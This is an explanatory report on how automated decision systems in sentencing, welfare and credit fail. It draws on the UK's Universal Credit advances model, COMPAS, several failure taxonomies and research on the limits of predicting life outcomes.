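# How automated decision systems fail in sentencing, welfare and credit

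## How automated decisions are made in sentencing, welfare and credit

An automated decision system is software that makes, or substantially shapes, a decision about a person by applying rules, a statistical score or a language model. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Benefit agencies use it to calculate payments and choose which claims to check, and lenders use it to decide who gets a loan and at what price.

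*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers automated decision systems ranging from a simple regression (a formula that weights each fact about a person and adds up the results) to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Its definition includes only systems that draw on patterns in past cases. Hand-written rules should be included too, because a badly written rule can stop someone's benefit just as a bad prediction can.

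Some of the harm these systems do comes from missing facts, wrong calculations or inconsistent behaviour. Other harm comes from software that works as designed but has a bad aim, or from people who benefit from the harm. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a decision is made, and a fairly ordinary case from British welfare includes most of the steps.

### One decision, from aim to appeal

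Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age in the United Kingdom. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment arrives may ask for an advance of up to the full estimated payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learning model on these requests and describes the model in a public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

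DWP wants to stop fraudulent advances before it pays them. It used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment first, but it wanted a check that would not affect most honest claimants.

"Fraud" is too vague for a model to learn directly, so developers choose a target, which is the recorded outcome they train the model to predict. Here the target comes from the outcomes of past advances. DWP's separate fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if an official then refuses the payment. This makes refusal a proxy for fraud, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The two can differ, since an official might refuse an honest person with poor paperwork or pay a fraudster with good paperwork.

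The Universal Credit computer system sends details of the claim to the model in real time. DWP withholds the list of these details under an exemption in freedom of information law, so outsiders mostly have to rely on DWP's own account of what the model uses. IMA (2026), a citizens' rights watchdog, reported in August 2026 that information DWP shared with it, partly on a site visit, had given it assurance that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model.

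The model is a supervised binary classifier. "Supervised" means that developers trained it on past requests labelled with their outcomes, and "binary" means that it sorts new requests into two classes, high risk and everything else. It outputs a score, in this case a probability that the advance is fraudulent. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score at which the system's decision changes. Setting the threshold is a policy choice because it determines how many honest people will wait while officials check for fraud.

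A request above the threshold goes to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. The employee sees no risk rating and is not told that the model flagged the request. DWP also mixes in control cases, so the employee cannot infer this from the referral alone. When the employee approves a flagged request, the payment reaches the claimant a median of one day later than for requests that no fraud control picked out.

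A human decides the requests that the model flags. DWP writes that other requests are "approved automatically", and a low score helped to decide those with no official involved. DWP nevertheless maintains that the model involves no automated decision-making, because a human always decides.

DWP tells claimants in its privacy policy that it may use artificial intelligence to process their data to prevent fraud. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal, as with any other payment decision, or ask for another advance, but has no separate way to challenge the model. Because the employee does not know that a model chose the case, they can hardly mention it to the claimant.

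### Rules, points, learned models and language models

Universal Credit software calculates awards by applying the regulations as programmers have coded them, without making predictions. Southport College's *Example Universal Credit monthly Statement Single Income* shows the calculation for an imaginary single claimant in the summer of 2026. The claimant gets a standard allowance of £316.98 and another £423.27 for a health condition. Savings of £10 don't reduce the award, so the total is £740.25 before rounding. Anybody with the statement can redo the arithmetic.

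Points-based scores are a step towards prediction. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in many parts of the United States consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that developed it, studied about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions and turned them into scored risk factors, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The factors predict whether a defendant will appear in court and whether they will commit a new offence before trial. Arnold Ventures used statistics to choose the factors and their points, and scoring a defendant then means going down the list and adding up the points.

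With a machine-learned model, a training program finds the weights and combinations, and there may be far too many for a person to add up by hand. The advances model is one example, and the credit models used by European banks are another. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) found that these banks score credit mainly with models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of branching questions. None of the 13 banks in the sample lets a model keep adjusting itself once it is in service, so it stays the same until somebody retrains it.

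In these fields, language models have so far mostly been used for tasks other than making the decision. EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator, lists summarising documents, drafting legal and marketing text, writing code and helping call-centre staff with customers' requests. When the European Central Bank talked to the same 13 banks for ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none reported using generative AI for credit scoring; they cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. A machine's summary may well still shape the decision, though, if a loan officer reads it instead of the applicant's file.

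### What the output does in each field

After a defendant is convicted, an automated system gives the judge a risk score as advice, and the judge weighs it along with everything else that bears on the sentence.

The best-known tool is COMPAS, commercial software from the American company Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. According to the state probation agency, DPCA, New York's version gives scores from one to ten for violence, reoffending and failure to appear in court, and checks for up to 19 needs thought to contribute to crime. Northpointe designed COMPAS for planning rehabilitation, and courts later began using it in sentencing. Wikipedia's *COMPAS (software)* traces this history through Wisconsin, whose corrections department adopted the tool statewide in 2012.

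Pretrial tools are used before conviction, when a judge has to decide, often quickly and with little information, what to do with a defendant. Liu and colleagues list the options as release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision or drug testing, money bail, and detention. Under the law, the judge typically considers two risks: that the defendant will not come back to court, and that he or she will commit a crime while free. The judge does not consider how much punishment the defendant deserves.

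COMPAS has separate scales for general recidivism and pretrial risk. Northpointe's *FAQ Document* says the company built the general recidivism scale on people at the presentence or probation stage, to predict any arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. It built the pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants from a study in one Michigan county, most of whom the court had released under supervision, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). A good result for one scale is therefore weak evidence about the other.

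Bail and sentencing decisions are often confused. Much of the best-known evidence about "sentencing algorithms" concerns bail, and *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) treats COMPAS as a pretrial tool. Liu and colleagues describe pretrial release correctly, then call the judges' choices "sentencing decisions" in the next sentence. Some of the confusion comes from the tools themselves, since *National Tools*, an undated survey of American counties, lists instruments in Oregon and Washington that officials can use at several stages from arrest to probation. The dispute over whether COMPAS makes worse errors about Black defendants has also been described as a dispute about sentencing. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) started that dispute, and Northpointe contests the claim.

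In welfare, software may act on a claim directly by granting it, setting its amount, stopping it, or passing it to an investigator. If an advance payment never arrives, the claimant may be unable to pay a bill that week, even if they later win an appeal. Refusing a claim before checking it therefore harms the claimant more than the delay caused by checking it first.

Lenders use credit models to approve, refuse or price loans. The American lender Upstart predicts repayment or future salary, and the prediction determines whether an applicant gets an offer and at what rate. Wang and colleagues quote the company's claim that it fully automated more than 70 per cent of its loans. Banks in the ECB workshops were more cautious and generally used models to support a human decision, except for small retail loans. At some banks, though, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers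 who asked.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and overpays 2,000 of them. The base rate, the share of a population in which the predicted outcome occurs, is then 2 per cent. The agency buys a detector that correctly flags 80 per cent of the overpaid claimants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
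| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system wrongly flags 4,900 people (false positives) and misses 400 it should have flagged (false negatives). Of its 6,500 flags, 1,600 are correct, or about 25 per cent. Although the detector sounds rather accurate, about three out of four people who get a letter have done nothing to deserve it.

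The reason is that there are so many more innocent people to be wrong about. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Only *s* and *f* describe the detector. In a population with a base rate of 8.5 per cent, about 60 per cent of the same detector's flags are right. The 8.5 per cent comes from a DWP letter of May 2026, summarised in Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which put overpayments at 8.5 per cent in Universal Credit and 3.2 per cent across all benefits. Those are shares of money, but the share of claimants could be quite different.

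Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the agency requires a higher score before it flags anyone, and the detector then catches 60 per cent of the overpaid and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. False positives fall from 4,900 to 1,960, and about 38 per cent of flags are correct, but false negatives double to 800. Choosing between the thresholds requires a judgement about how bad each error is.

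A model is calibrated if its risk scores match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30 per cent of claimants given a 30 per cent risk of overpayment turn out to have been overpaid. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated model may still fail to distinguish between claimants. If 2 per cent of 100,000 claimants were overpaid, a model that gave every claimant a score of 2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whom to check.

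Agencies often report how a model compares with random selection. DWP says that its advances model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random sample, which includes some low-risk requests so that officials can look for false negatives. The ratio is encouraging, but it does not show how often the model's flags are right. That could be 6 per cent or 60 per cent of the time, depending on how much fraud the sample contained.

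### How widely courts, lenders and agencies use them

Most figures on the use of risk scores in American courts are about bail. The usual figure, from 2019, is that over 60 per cent of the population lives somewhere that uses a pretrial risk tool. *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption has continued since then. Court staff in Missoula, Montana, completed 1,185 Public Safety Assessments in 2025, the sum of the quarterly counts in the Montana Office of Court Administrator's *Missoula* (2026). These figures don't show how many sentences are informed by a score.

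Finance has more surveys. EBA found 92 per cent of EU banks using AI in 2025, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) put adoption at 75 per cent for classical machine learning and 71 per cent for generative AI. These figures are easy to misread because they cover AI used for any purpose, including taking minutes. The count for credit scoring is much lower. Ten banks in the ECB workshops used AI for it. They made up about 67 per cent of the large banks that reported doing so, which implies roughly 15 of the 110 banks in the 2024 supervisory data. That figure understates how many lenders rely on a statistical score. As Singh and colleagues note, it remains unclear whether logistic regression, a long-established scoring method, counts as AI under EU law.

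In British welfare, the advances model was the only machine-learning model DWP had in live service at scale in July 2025. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* had earlier reported pilots for claims involving housing, savings, self-employment and people living together. DWP will not say how many requests the advances model scores, but Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* puts the number at almost a million a year.

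The model has achieved less than that scale suggests. DWP says it helped cut advances fraud by more than half. But the department's most senior official told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* If the campaigners' figure holds for all three years, that is roughly one rejection for every 400 requests scored.

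## Five kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

A low number of rejections could mean that the advances model lacks the facts that would reveal fraud, that it combines good facts badly, or that there is little fraud left to find. The same uncertainty arises when a system harms someone, and the right response depends on the cause.

Three kinds of failure are capability failures, which are harms that better information, calculation or consistency would have prevented without changing the system's aim. Ignorance means the facts needed for a sound decision are not in the data or cannot be known at the time. Error means the facts or rules exist, but the system records, links, codes or calculates them wrongly. Impaired reliability means a system that can decide correctly does so only some of the time, or stops doing so as conditions change.

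The other two kinds can occur in a system that performs perfectly. A value failure, or misaligned values, is a harm that remains even when the system does its assigned job well, because it has the wrong aim or weighs errors wrongly. An incentive failure, or corrupted incentives, is a harm that arises or persists because it benefits someone who builds, buys, runs or is scored by the system.

### A working test

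A simple thought experiment separates most cases. It is a rule of thumb, not an established method, though AI-safety researchers distinguish similarly between incompetent systems and competent ones with bad goals.

We can tell these failures apart by imagining a system with the same aim that had perfect information, calculated perfectly and behaved the same way every time. If the harm would disappear, it was a capability failure, and imagining the three improvements one at a time shows which kind. If the harm would remain, the question is whether the aim was mistaken or whether someone gained from the harm.

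"Aim" here means the system's actual job, which for a predictive model is its target and the weight it gives to each type of error. Suppose a court wants to prevent crime but uses a model that predicts rearrest. Even a perfect forecast of rearrest would give higher scores to people in heavily policed areas. Because perfect prediction would not remove this harm, it counts as a value failure. Someone who took "preventing crime" as the aim would call the same harm ignorance, because nobody has a full record of crimes. People could agree on every fact and still classify the harm differently, so it helps to state the aim first.

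The supposition must also cover the staff who use the output. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, argue that a process can be flawed even when one of its components is flawless. They cite a child-welfare tool that was more accurate than the existing practice, but caseworkers overrode its risk estimates more often than was justified. If an investigator supposes only that the software is perfect, that harm remains, and the investigator might wrongly attribute it to a bad aim.

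### One loan refusal, five causes

Nadia, an imaginary delivery driver, asks a lender for £6,000 to replace her van. She would repay the loan in full, but the lender's software rejects her application, and she loses her delivery contract.

In the first version, Nadia has never borrowed and has paid her rent in cash, on time, for nine years. Nothing in the lender's data distinguishes her from someone who will default. This is a failure of ignorance, because a lender that knew her rent history would approve the loan.

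Now suppose the lender has all the facts it needs, but a credit agency has attached another woman's unpaid debt to Nadia's file because the two share a name and a date of birth. This is a case of error, because Nadia would have got the van if the agency had linked the debt correctly.

A system with impaired reliability can do a task but does it inconsistently. Suppose a language model adds up Nadia's income from her bank statements. Given the same statements repeatedly, it finds the right total seven times in ten and otherwise skips some of her wages. When it processes her application, it happens to skip some.

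As an example of a value failure, suppose a model is built to predict any late payment within two years. It correctly predicts that Nadia will pay one instalment eleven days late after a slow January and then clear the debt. The lender treats this like a default and refuses her. Better information would only make the refusal more certain. Nobody benefits, since the lender loses a profitable customer.

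The last version is an incentive failure. The software correctly rates Nadia a safe borrower, but a manager has set the threshold so high that she fails anyway. A partner firm pays the lender commission whenever a refused applicant takes out one of the firm's more expensive loans. Pointing out the mistake might be enough to change the late-payment target, but the manager already knows what the threshold does.

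Nadia gets the same letter every time.

Real cases can have more than one cause. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how a $1.4 billion contract led a governor of Indiana to persist with a welfare automation system that increased denials by 54 per cent. If some of those denials were processing mistakes, they would count as capability failures under the test, because perfect processing would have prevented them. But the contract would still help explain why the mistakes continued. When a case turns out to be a capability failure, it is therefore worth asking why nobody has fixed it.

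### Classifications based on broken systems

Raji and colleagues built their classification from a database of over 800 cases that journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI or data-driven, and in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They tagged each case with the element that had failed, then merged the tags until they had four groups:

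- Impossible tasks. Some have no plausible link between the data and the prediction, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others are impossible in practice. Predictive policing, for example, would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, which do not exist.
- Engineering failures, meaning poor design, careless implementation or missing safety features.
- Post-deployment failures, which appear when conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in ways its designers did not expect.
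- Communication failures, where a seller or developer makes false or exaggerated claims about what the system can do.

A case can belong in more than one category. In 2011 Idaho tried to build a formula to limit assistance under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and nonsensical values. Raji and colleagues class this as an implementation failure. They also list a working appeal as a missing safety feature, because the staff who reviewed appeals felt unable to question the formula's results. In the five-part classification, the bad records are an error, and the weak appeal is a reason the error went uncorrected.

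Raji and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the technology had worked. Their collection is good evidence of the many ways systems break, but it cannot show how often a working system does harm.

### Seven flaws of predictive decisions

Wang and colleagues started from a type of decision instead of a set of accidents. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and someone decides about the person on that basis. They identify seven flaws:

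1. A good prediction may lead to a bad decision. A high bail amount, set because a defendant looks risky, can itself make reoffending more likely.
2. The target may differ from what the decision-maker cares about, as arrest differs from crime.
3. The people a system scores may differ from those in its training data. Some places use the Public Safety Assessment even though violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool.
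4. Some social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, partly because people commit some crimes on the spur of the moment.
5. Performance may differ between groups in ways that no change to the algorithm can fix. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated score cannot guarantee them the same false positive rate.
6. People may have no effective way to contest a decision. Proper explanations and reviews take staff time, which automation was supposed to save.
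7. People adapt to the score. Some borrowers take out store cards to improve their credit scores without becoming any better able to repay. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

These flaws do not match the five kinds of failure one to one. Limits to prediction are mostly a matter of ignorance, and a once-sound model can become unreliable when the cases it scores differ from its training data. A badly chosen target is a value failure. When people game their scores, the failure is one of incentives. Lack of contestability is harder to classify because it can leave any of the five kinds of failure uncorrected.

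Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for all seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of each flaw in every system. For COMPAS, they report concrete evidence of every flaw except gaming. For the lender Upstart, they report concrete evidence only of limits to prediction, and rely on related systems or their own analysis for the other six. They attribute such gaps in the evidence partly to developers' secrecy.

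Their scheme leaves out hand-written rules, so it would not cover a coding mistake in Universal Credit. It also leaves out objections to whole institutions, such as the criminal justice system, because an individual decision-maker could dismiss them as someone else's responsibility.

### Classifications built from incident reports

In *How Does AI Fail Us?*, Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023) analysed reports of 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023 and derived six modes of failure: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. Unlike Raji and colleagues, they give misaligned values a separate category.

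The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has a more technical scheme. Its *GMF* page sets out three linked lists, covering the system's goals, the methods behind it and the causes of failure. An annotator might record "face recognition" as the goal, a type of neural network as the method and "distributional bias" as the cause. Annotators mark each label "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if it is only probable.

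That caution is sensible, because annotators mostly work from news reports. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* describes a first round of annotation covering 41 incidents. The expert annotators gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes. They often had to guess, and just over half of all their labels were only "potential".

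The most common known cause on the database's page is generalisation failure, with 68 incidents. This roughly means that a system does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. We can learn little about courts or lenders from this count, because the most common known goals on the same page are autonomous driving and face recognition. The scheme covers only technical causes, so a lender's commission would not appear in it. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add perspectives from ethics and governance.

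### Incompetence and misdirected competence

The AI-safety distinction comes closest to the working test. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes harms caused by incompetence, where a system is bad at some task, from harms caused by misdirected competence, where the system is dangerous because it is good at one. The paper argues that the two call for different and sometimes conflicting work. For example, reducing a language model's false statements helps if the worry is incompetence, but a researcher who fears that future systems will pursue goals against human interests may object because it makes the system more capable.

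Capability failures correspond to incompetence, and value and incentive failures correspond roughly to misdirected competence. This correspondence does not hold for biased data. Jha and colleagues treat predictive policing as an incompetence harm because models learn shallow or biased associations. Under the working test, however, a model that accurately predicts where police will make arrests is competent at its assigned job, and the fault lies in giving it that job.

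Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn a related distinction into a measurement. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance the inconsistent part. In the version where a language model reads Nadia's statements, let *p* be the share of runs in which the lender approves her, and score approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Since approval is the right answer, the average squared error is

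(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*.

With *p* = 0.7, the bias term is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so 70 per cent of the error comes from inconsistency. If the software refused her every time, all of the error would be bias.

Repeating a decision is therefore a good way to detect one form of impaired reliability, but it is much less useful for identifying the other kinds of failure. A stranger's debt on Nadia's file and a badly chosen target would both make the system refuse her consistently, but only the second is a value failure. Hägele and colleagues' description of bias-dominated failures as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective would therefore often be wrong for a lender's system.

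Researchers tested AI models from 2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, and found that errors became more inconsistent the longer the models spent reasoning. The tests didn't cover software that handles loans or benefits, so the result is only a reason to check such software for inconsistency.

### The same refusal under each scheme

The table shows where Nadia's five refusals would probably fall in each scheme. The entries for Zhan and colleagues' scheme are the least certain because they are based only on the names of its modes.

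| Cause of the refusal | Raji and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | AI Incident Database | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: no record of her rent | Impossible task, or design failure if the lender could have got the record | Limits to prediction | Unclear | Incomplete data attribute capture | Incompetence |
| Error: another woman's debt | Implementation failure | Lack of contestability, if she cannot correct it | Artifact malfunction | None of the common labels | Incompetence |
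| Impaired reliability: income misread on some runs | Robustness issue | No clear place | Artifact malfunction | Generalisation failure ("potential") | Incompetence |
| Value failure: late payment treated as default | Design failure | Target mismatch | Value misalignment | No technical cause | Misdirected competence |
| Incentive failure: commission on refusals | Outside the scheme | Target mismatch | Artifact misuse or value misalignment | No technical cause | Misdirected competence |

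The late-payment target is the clearest example of the disagreement. Raji and colleagues would call it a design failure because they count choosing a target as part of engineering. That puts it in the same broad group as another woman's debt, although a programmer could correct the debt without asking anyone what the lender should care about.

The schemes cover the commission least well. None has a category for someone profiting from the harm, though Jha and colleagues come close with "malicious use", their term for powerful or malicious people using AI for their own ends. An investigator who relied on these schemes could record the refusal accurately without ever asking who was paid.

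### Broken systems and systems that work as designed

The classifications reflect a wider dispute about which question to ask first. Raji and colleagues say it should be whether a system works, because a system that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They add that poor performance is often easier to measure than other harms, so evidence of it is hard to dismiss. The law is also better prepared to deal with it, since regulators already have powers over false advertising and defective products.

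They complain that even critics tend to assume the technology works. Audits of hiring software, for example, check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely check whether it can identify good workers.

O'Sullivan (2026) takes the opposite view in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*. He writes that the threat to marginalised communities is that the technology "will work exactly as designed". His main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. He says it was designed to recover as much money as possible, with no instruction to protect due process.

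The example does not fit the claim very well. A system meant to detect fraud flagged families who had committed none, and Wang and colleagues report that many of the decisions were based on incorrect data. With perfect information, those families would not have been accused, so this is a capability failure under the working test. O'Sullivan is more convincing on how errors are weighed. If the state recovers money when an accusation is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, officials have little reason to look for mistakes.

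Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives a better example, pretrial detention. He asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed arguably fails to treat them as responsible for their own choices, even if the forecast is perfect. He presents this as a debate worth having and doesn't take a side.

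Narayanan also raises a problem with starting from performance. Employers buy hiring tools despite a lack of evidence that they work, and he and a co-author suggest that the buyers "simply don't care", because the tools save money and provide a legal defence. If so, proving that a tool fails may not end its use. This is only a hypothesis, and Wang and colleagues point to many systems whose owners shut them down after researchers or journalists revealed how badly they performed, though the publicity may have contributed as much to those decisions as the proof.

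The two camps are partly answering different questions. Checking whether a system works is usually the easier first step, and a bad result may settle the matter. But that doesn't mean broken systems do the most harm, and incident collections can't show whether they do, because a harmful policy that runs smoothly may never be recognized as an incident. Karpf, in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, thinks both kinds of worry are useful but warns against conflating them. The choice between them is not purely technical. Ananny and Hudson (2025) observe that people's stories about why systems fail reveal how they think systems and societies should work.

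### When accuracy is a choice

One objection to the whole classification is that every capability failure may really be a value failure, because accuracy costs money and deciding how much to spend on it is a value choice.

Suppose a check that would catch the incorrect debt on Nadia's file costs £4 per application. A lender with 50,000 applications a year would pay £200,000, and if the check prevented 100 wrongful refusals, each would cost £2,000 to avoid. A lender that declines to pay has decided, in effect, that avoiding a wrongful refusal is worth less than £2,000.

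The objection is right about the lender's decision, but the distinction still holds. Refusing Nadia was an error because correct linking would have prevented it. The decision not to pay for the check has a separate explanation. The lender may have weighed errors poorly or wanted to save money at her expense. The distinction is useful because a programmer can fix the link, but only the lender can change the budget.

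Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by widening access than by improving its predictions. For example, an agency with £1 million can make 1,000 grants of £1,000. If it uses a crude model and 70 per cent of the grants reach the people most in need, it helps 700 of them. If it spends £100,000 on a better model, it can make only 900 grants, and about 78 per cent must reach the neediest to help as many of them. The agency could therefore be right to keep the crude model, even though some people would miss out because of its mistakes.

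A harder version of the objection is that the test requires a fixed aim, which officials may not have. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators rarely have a fixed aim before they choose a policy, and that they discover how much they value speed or accuracy by comparing particular options. This is less of a problem with software than with a human official, because somebody has to enter a target and a threshold. Those settings can serve as the aim, even if a programmer picked them for convenience.

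The objection is strongest where nobody can obtain the missing facts. A court with perfect information would not detain a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, so under the test, that detention counts as ignorance. But courts can't get that information however much they spend, and they still have to decide how many such people they are willing to jail.

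## Decisions made without enough information

More data would have helped Nadia's lender, which lacked only her rent history, but it would help a court much less, because the court has to guess what a defendant will do next month.

### Why facts are missing

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 American families to find out why predictions about people go wrong. The families belonged to a long-running study. Other researchers had used the study's records from birth to age nine to predict each child's grades at fifteen, on a scale from 1.00 to 4.00. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately included many children whose grades the best algorithm had predicted badly.

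Some of these children's grades depended on later events. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the records ended, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. The algorithm predicted that Charles would average 3.15, but he averaged 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the one term that the study measured, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

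In other cases nobody had recorded the relevant fact. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. A record can also be too coarse. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police, but the data didn't distinguish Hennessey from any other child who had ticked that box.

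Some people leave few records. As the development policy site Devpolicy points out, a salaried worker has fairly consistent records of wages and taxes, while someone who sells food from home may have almost none.

Even with good records, a model can only apply group averages to individuals. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants with the same recorded history reoffend. The best available score for each of them is 30 per cent, which is correct for the group but gives a judge no way to tell the 30 who will reoffend from the 70 who won't.

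### How much error more data can remove

Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data have different outcomes. Learning error comes from the gap between the model's estimate for those people and their true average. If reoffending counts as 1 and not reoffending as 0, a perfect estimate of 0.3 for the hundred defendants still leaves an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model trained on too few cases that estimates 0.4 adds a learning error of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01.

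More cases can remove the 0.01 but not the 0.21, though a new fact might reduce the 0.21. Suppose the court learns which defendants have stable housing, and this divides them into 50 people with a 10 per cent risk and 50 with a 50 per cent risk. The average error falls to (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. "Irreducible" error is therefore irreducible only with the facts at hand. Recording more facts would remove some of it, but not the part that depends on future events.

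Each added fact divides people into smaller groups and makes the averages harder to learn. The family study had 12,942 variables about each child. Even if each were a yes-or-no question, there would be more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

Researchers often report the result as explained variance, or R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)².

Here *y* is what happened to each person, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average outcome in the training data. A model scores 1 if it is always right, 0 if it does only as well as predicting the average for everyone, and below 0 if it does worse than that. In the housing example, R² is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19.

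### The Fragile Families Challenge

The algorithm that misjudged Bella and Charles came from a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). Researchers competed to predict six outcomes for families whose children were born in large American cities around 2000. The outcomes, measured when the child was fifteen, were the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined job training.

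Teams received background data on 4,242 families, including interviews with parents, teachers and the children. They also received the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers withheld the rest to score the predictions. Because 160 teams submitted valid entries using many different methods, one team's lack of skill could not explain a poor result.

The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a closely related measure. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction and job loss, the largest errors were for families who experienced the event.

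That last pattern matters for welfare, because an agency that hoped to help before a crisis would want to find those families. Benefit agencies deal with eviction, hardship and unemployment, but their files are unlikely to include an interview with the child's teacher. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model is accurate enough for its purpose, and whether it beats a simple one by enough to justify the cost.

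The contest is weaker evidence about other welfare decisions. Entrants predicted outcomes six years ahead, while a fraud check on an advance payment assesses a claim somebody has just made. They also used survey answers, which differ from administrative data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the scores do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, since larger datasets with better variables might allow better predictions. But it accepts that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people.

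Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the contest, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either "luck plays a major role in people's lives" or social scientists' theories were missing important variables.

### Richer data and newer models

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports weak predictions for 484 outcomes from the same family study, which makes it less likely that the original six were just an unlucky choice. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a formula with a single variable was only 0.01. These are preliminary figures from half of the families, and the researchers plan to repeat the analysis on the other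 half.

Household income was an exception, with an R² of 0.53. Lundberg and colleagues had suggested that prediction might work better when an outcome's earlier value is a good guide to its later one, which seems likely for income. An agency is therefore more likely to succeed at predicting who will be poor than who will face eviction.

A Dutch contest tested whether much larger datasets would improve predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 researchers' attempts to predict who would have a child within three years. Some of them used government registers covering nearly six million people. Births have little to do with fraud or default, but registers record them reliably, and doctors know enough about conception to estimate how much depends on chance.

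The best register model found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of those it picked out did have one. Sivak and colleagues combine these two shares into a measure called F1, on which a perfect score is 1. This model, an established type built from decision trees, scored 0.59. A language model adapted to people's life histories scored 0.57, as did a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events. Beyond about 100,000 training cases, adding more people made little difference.

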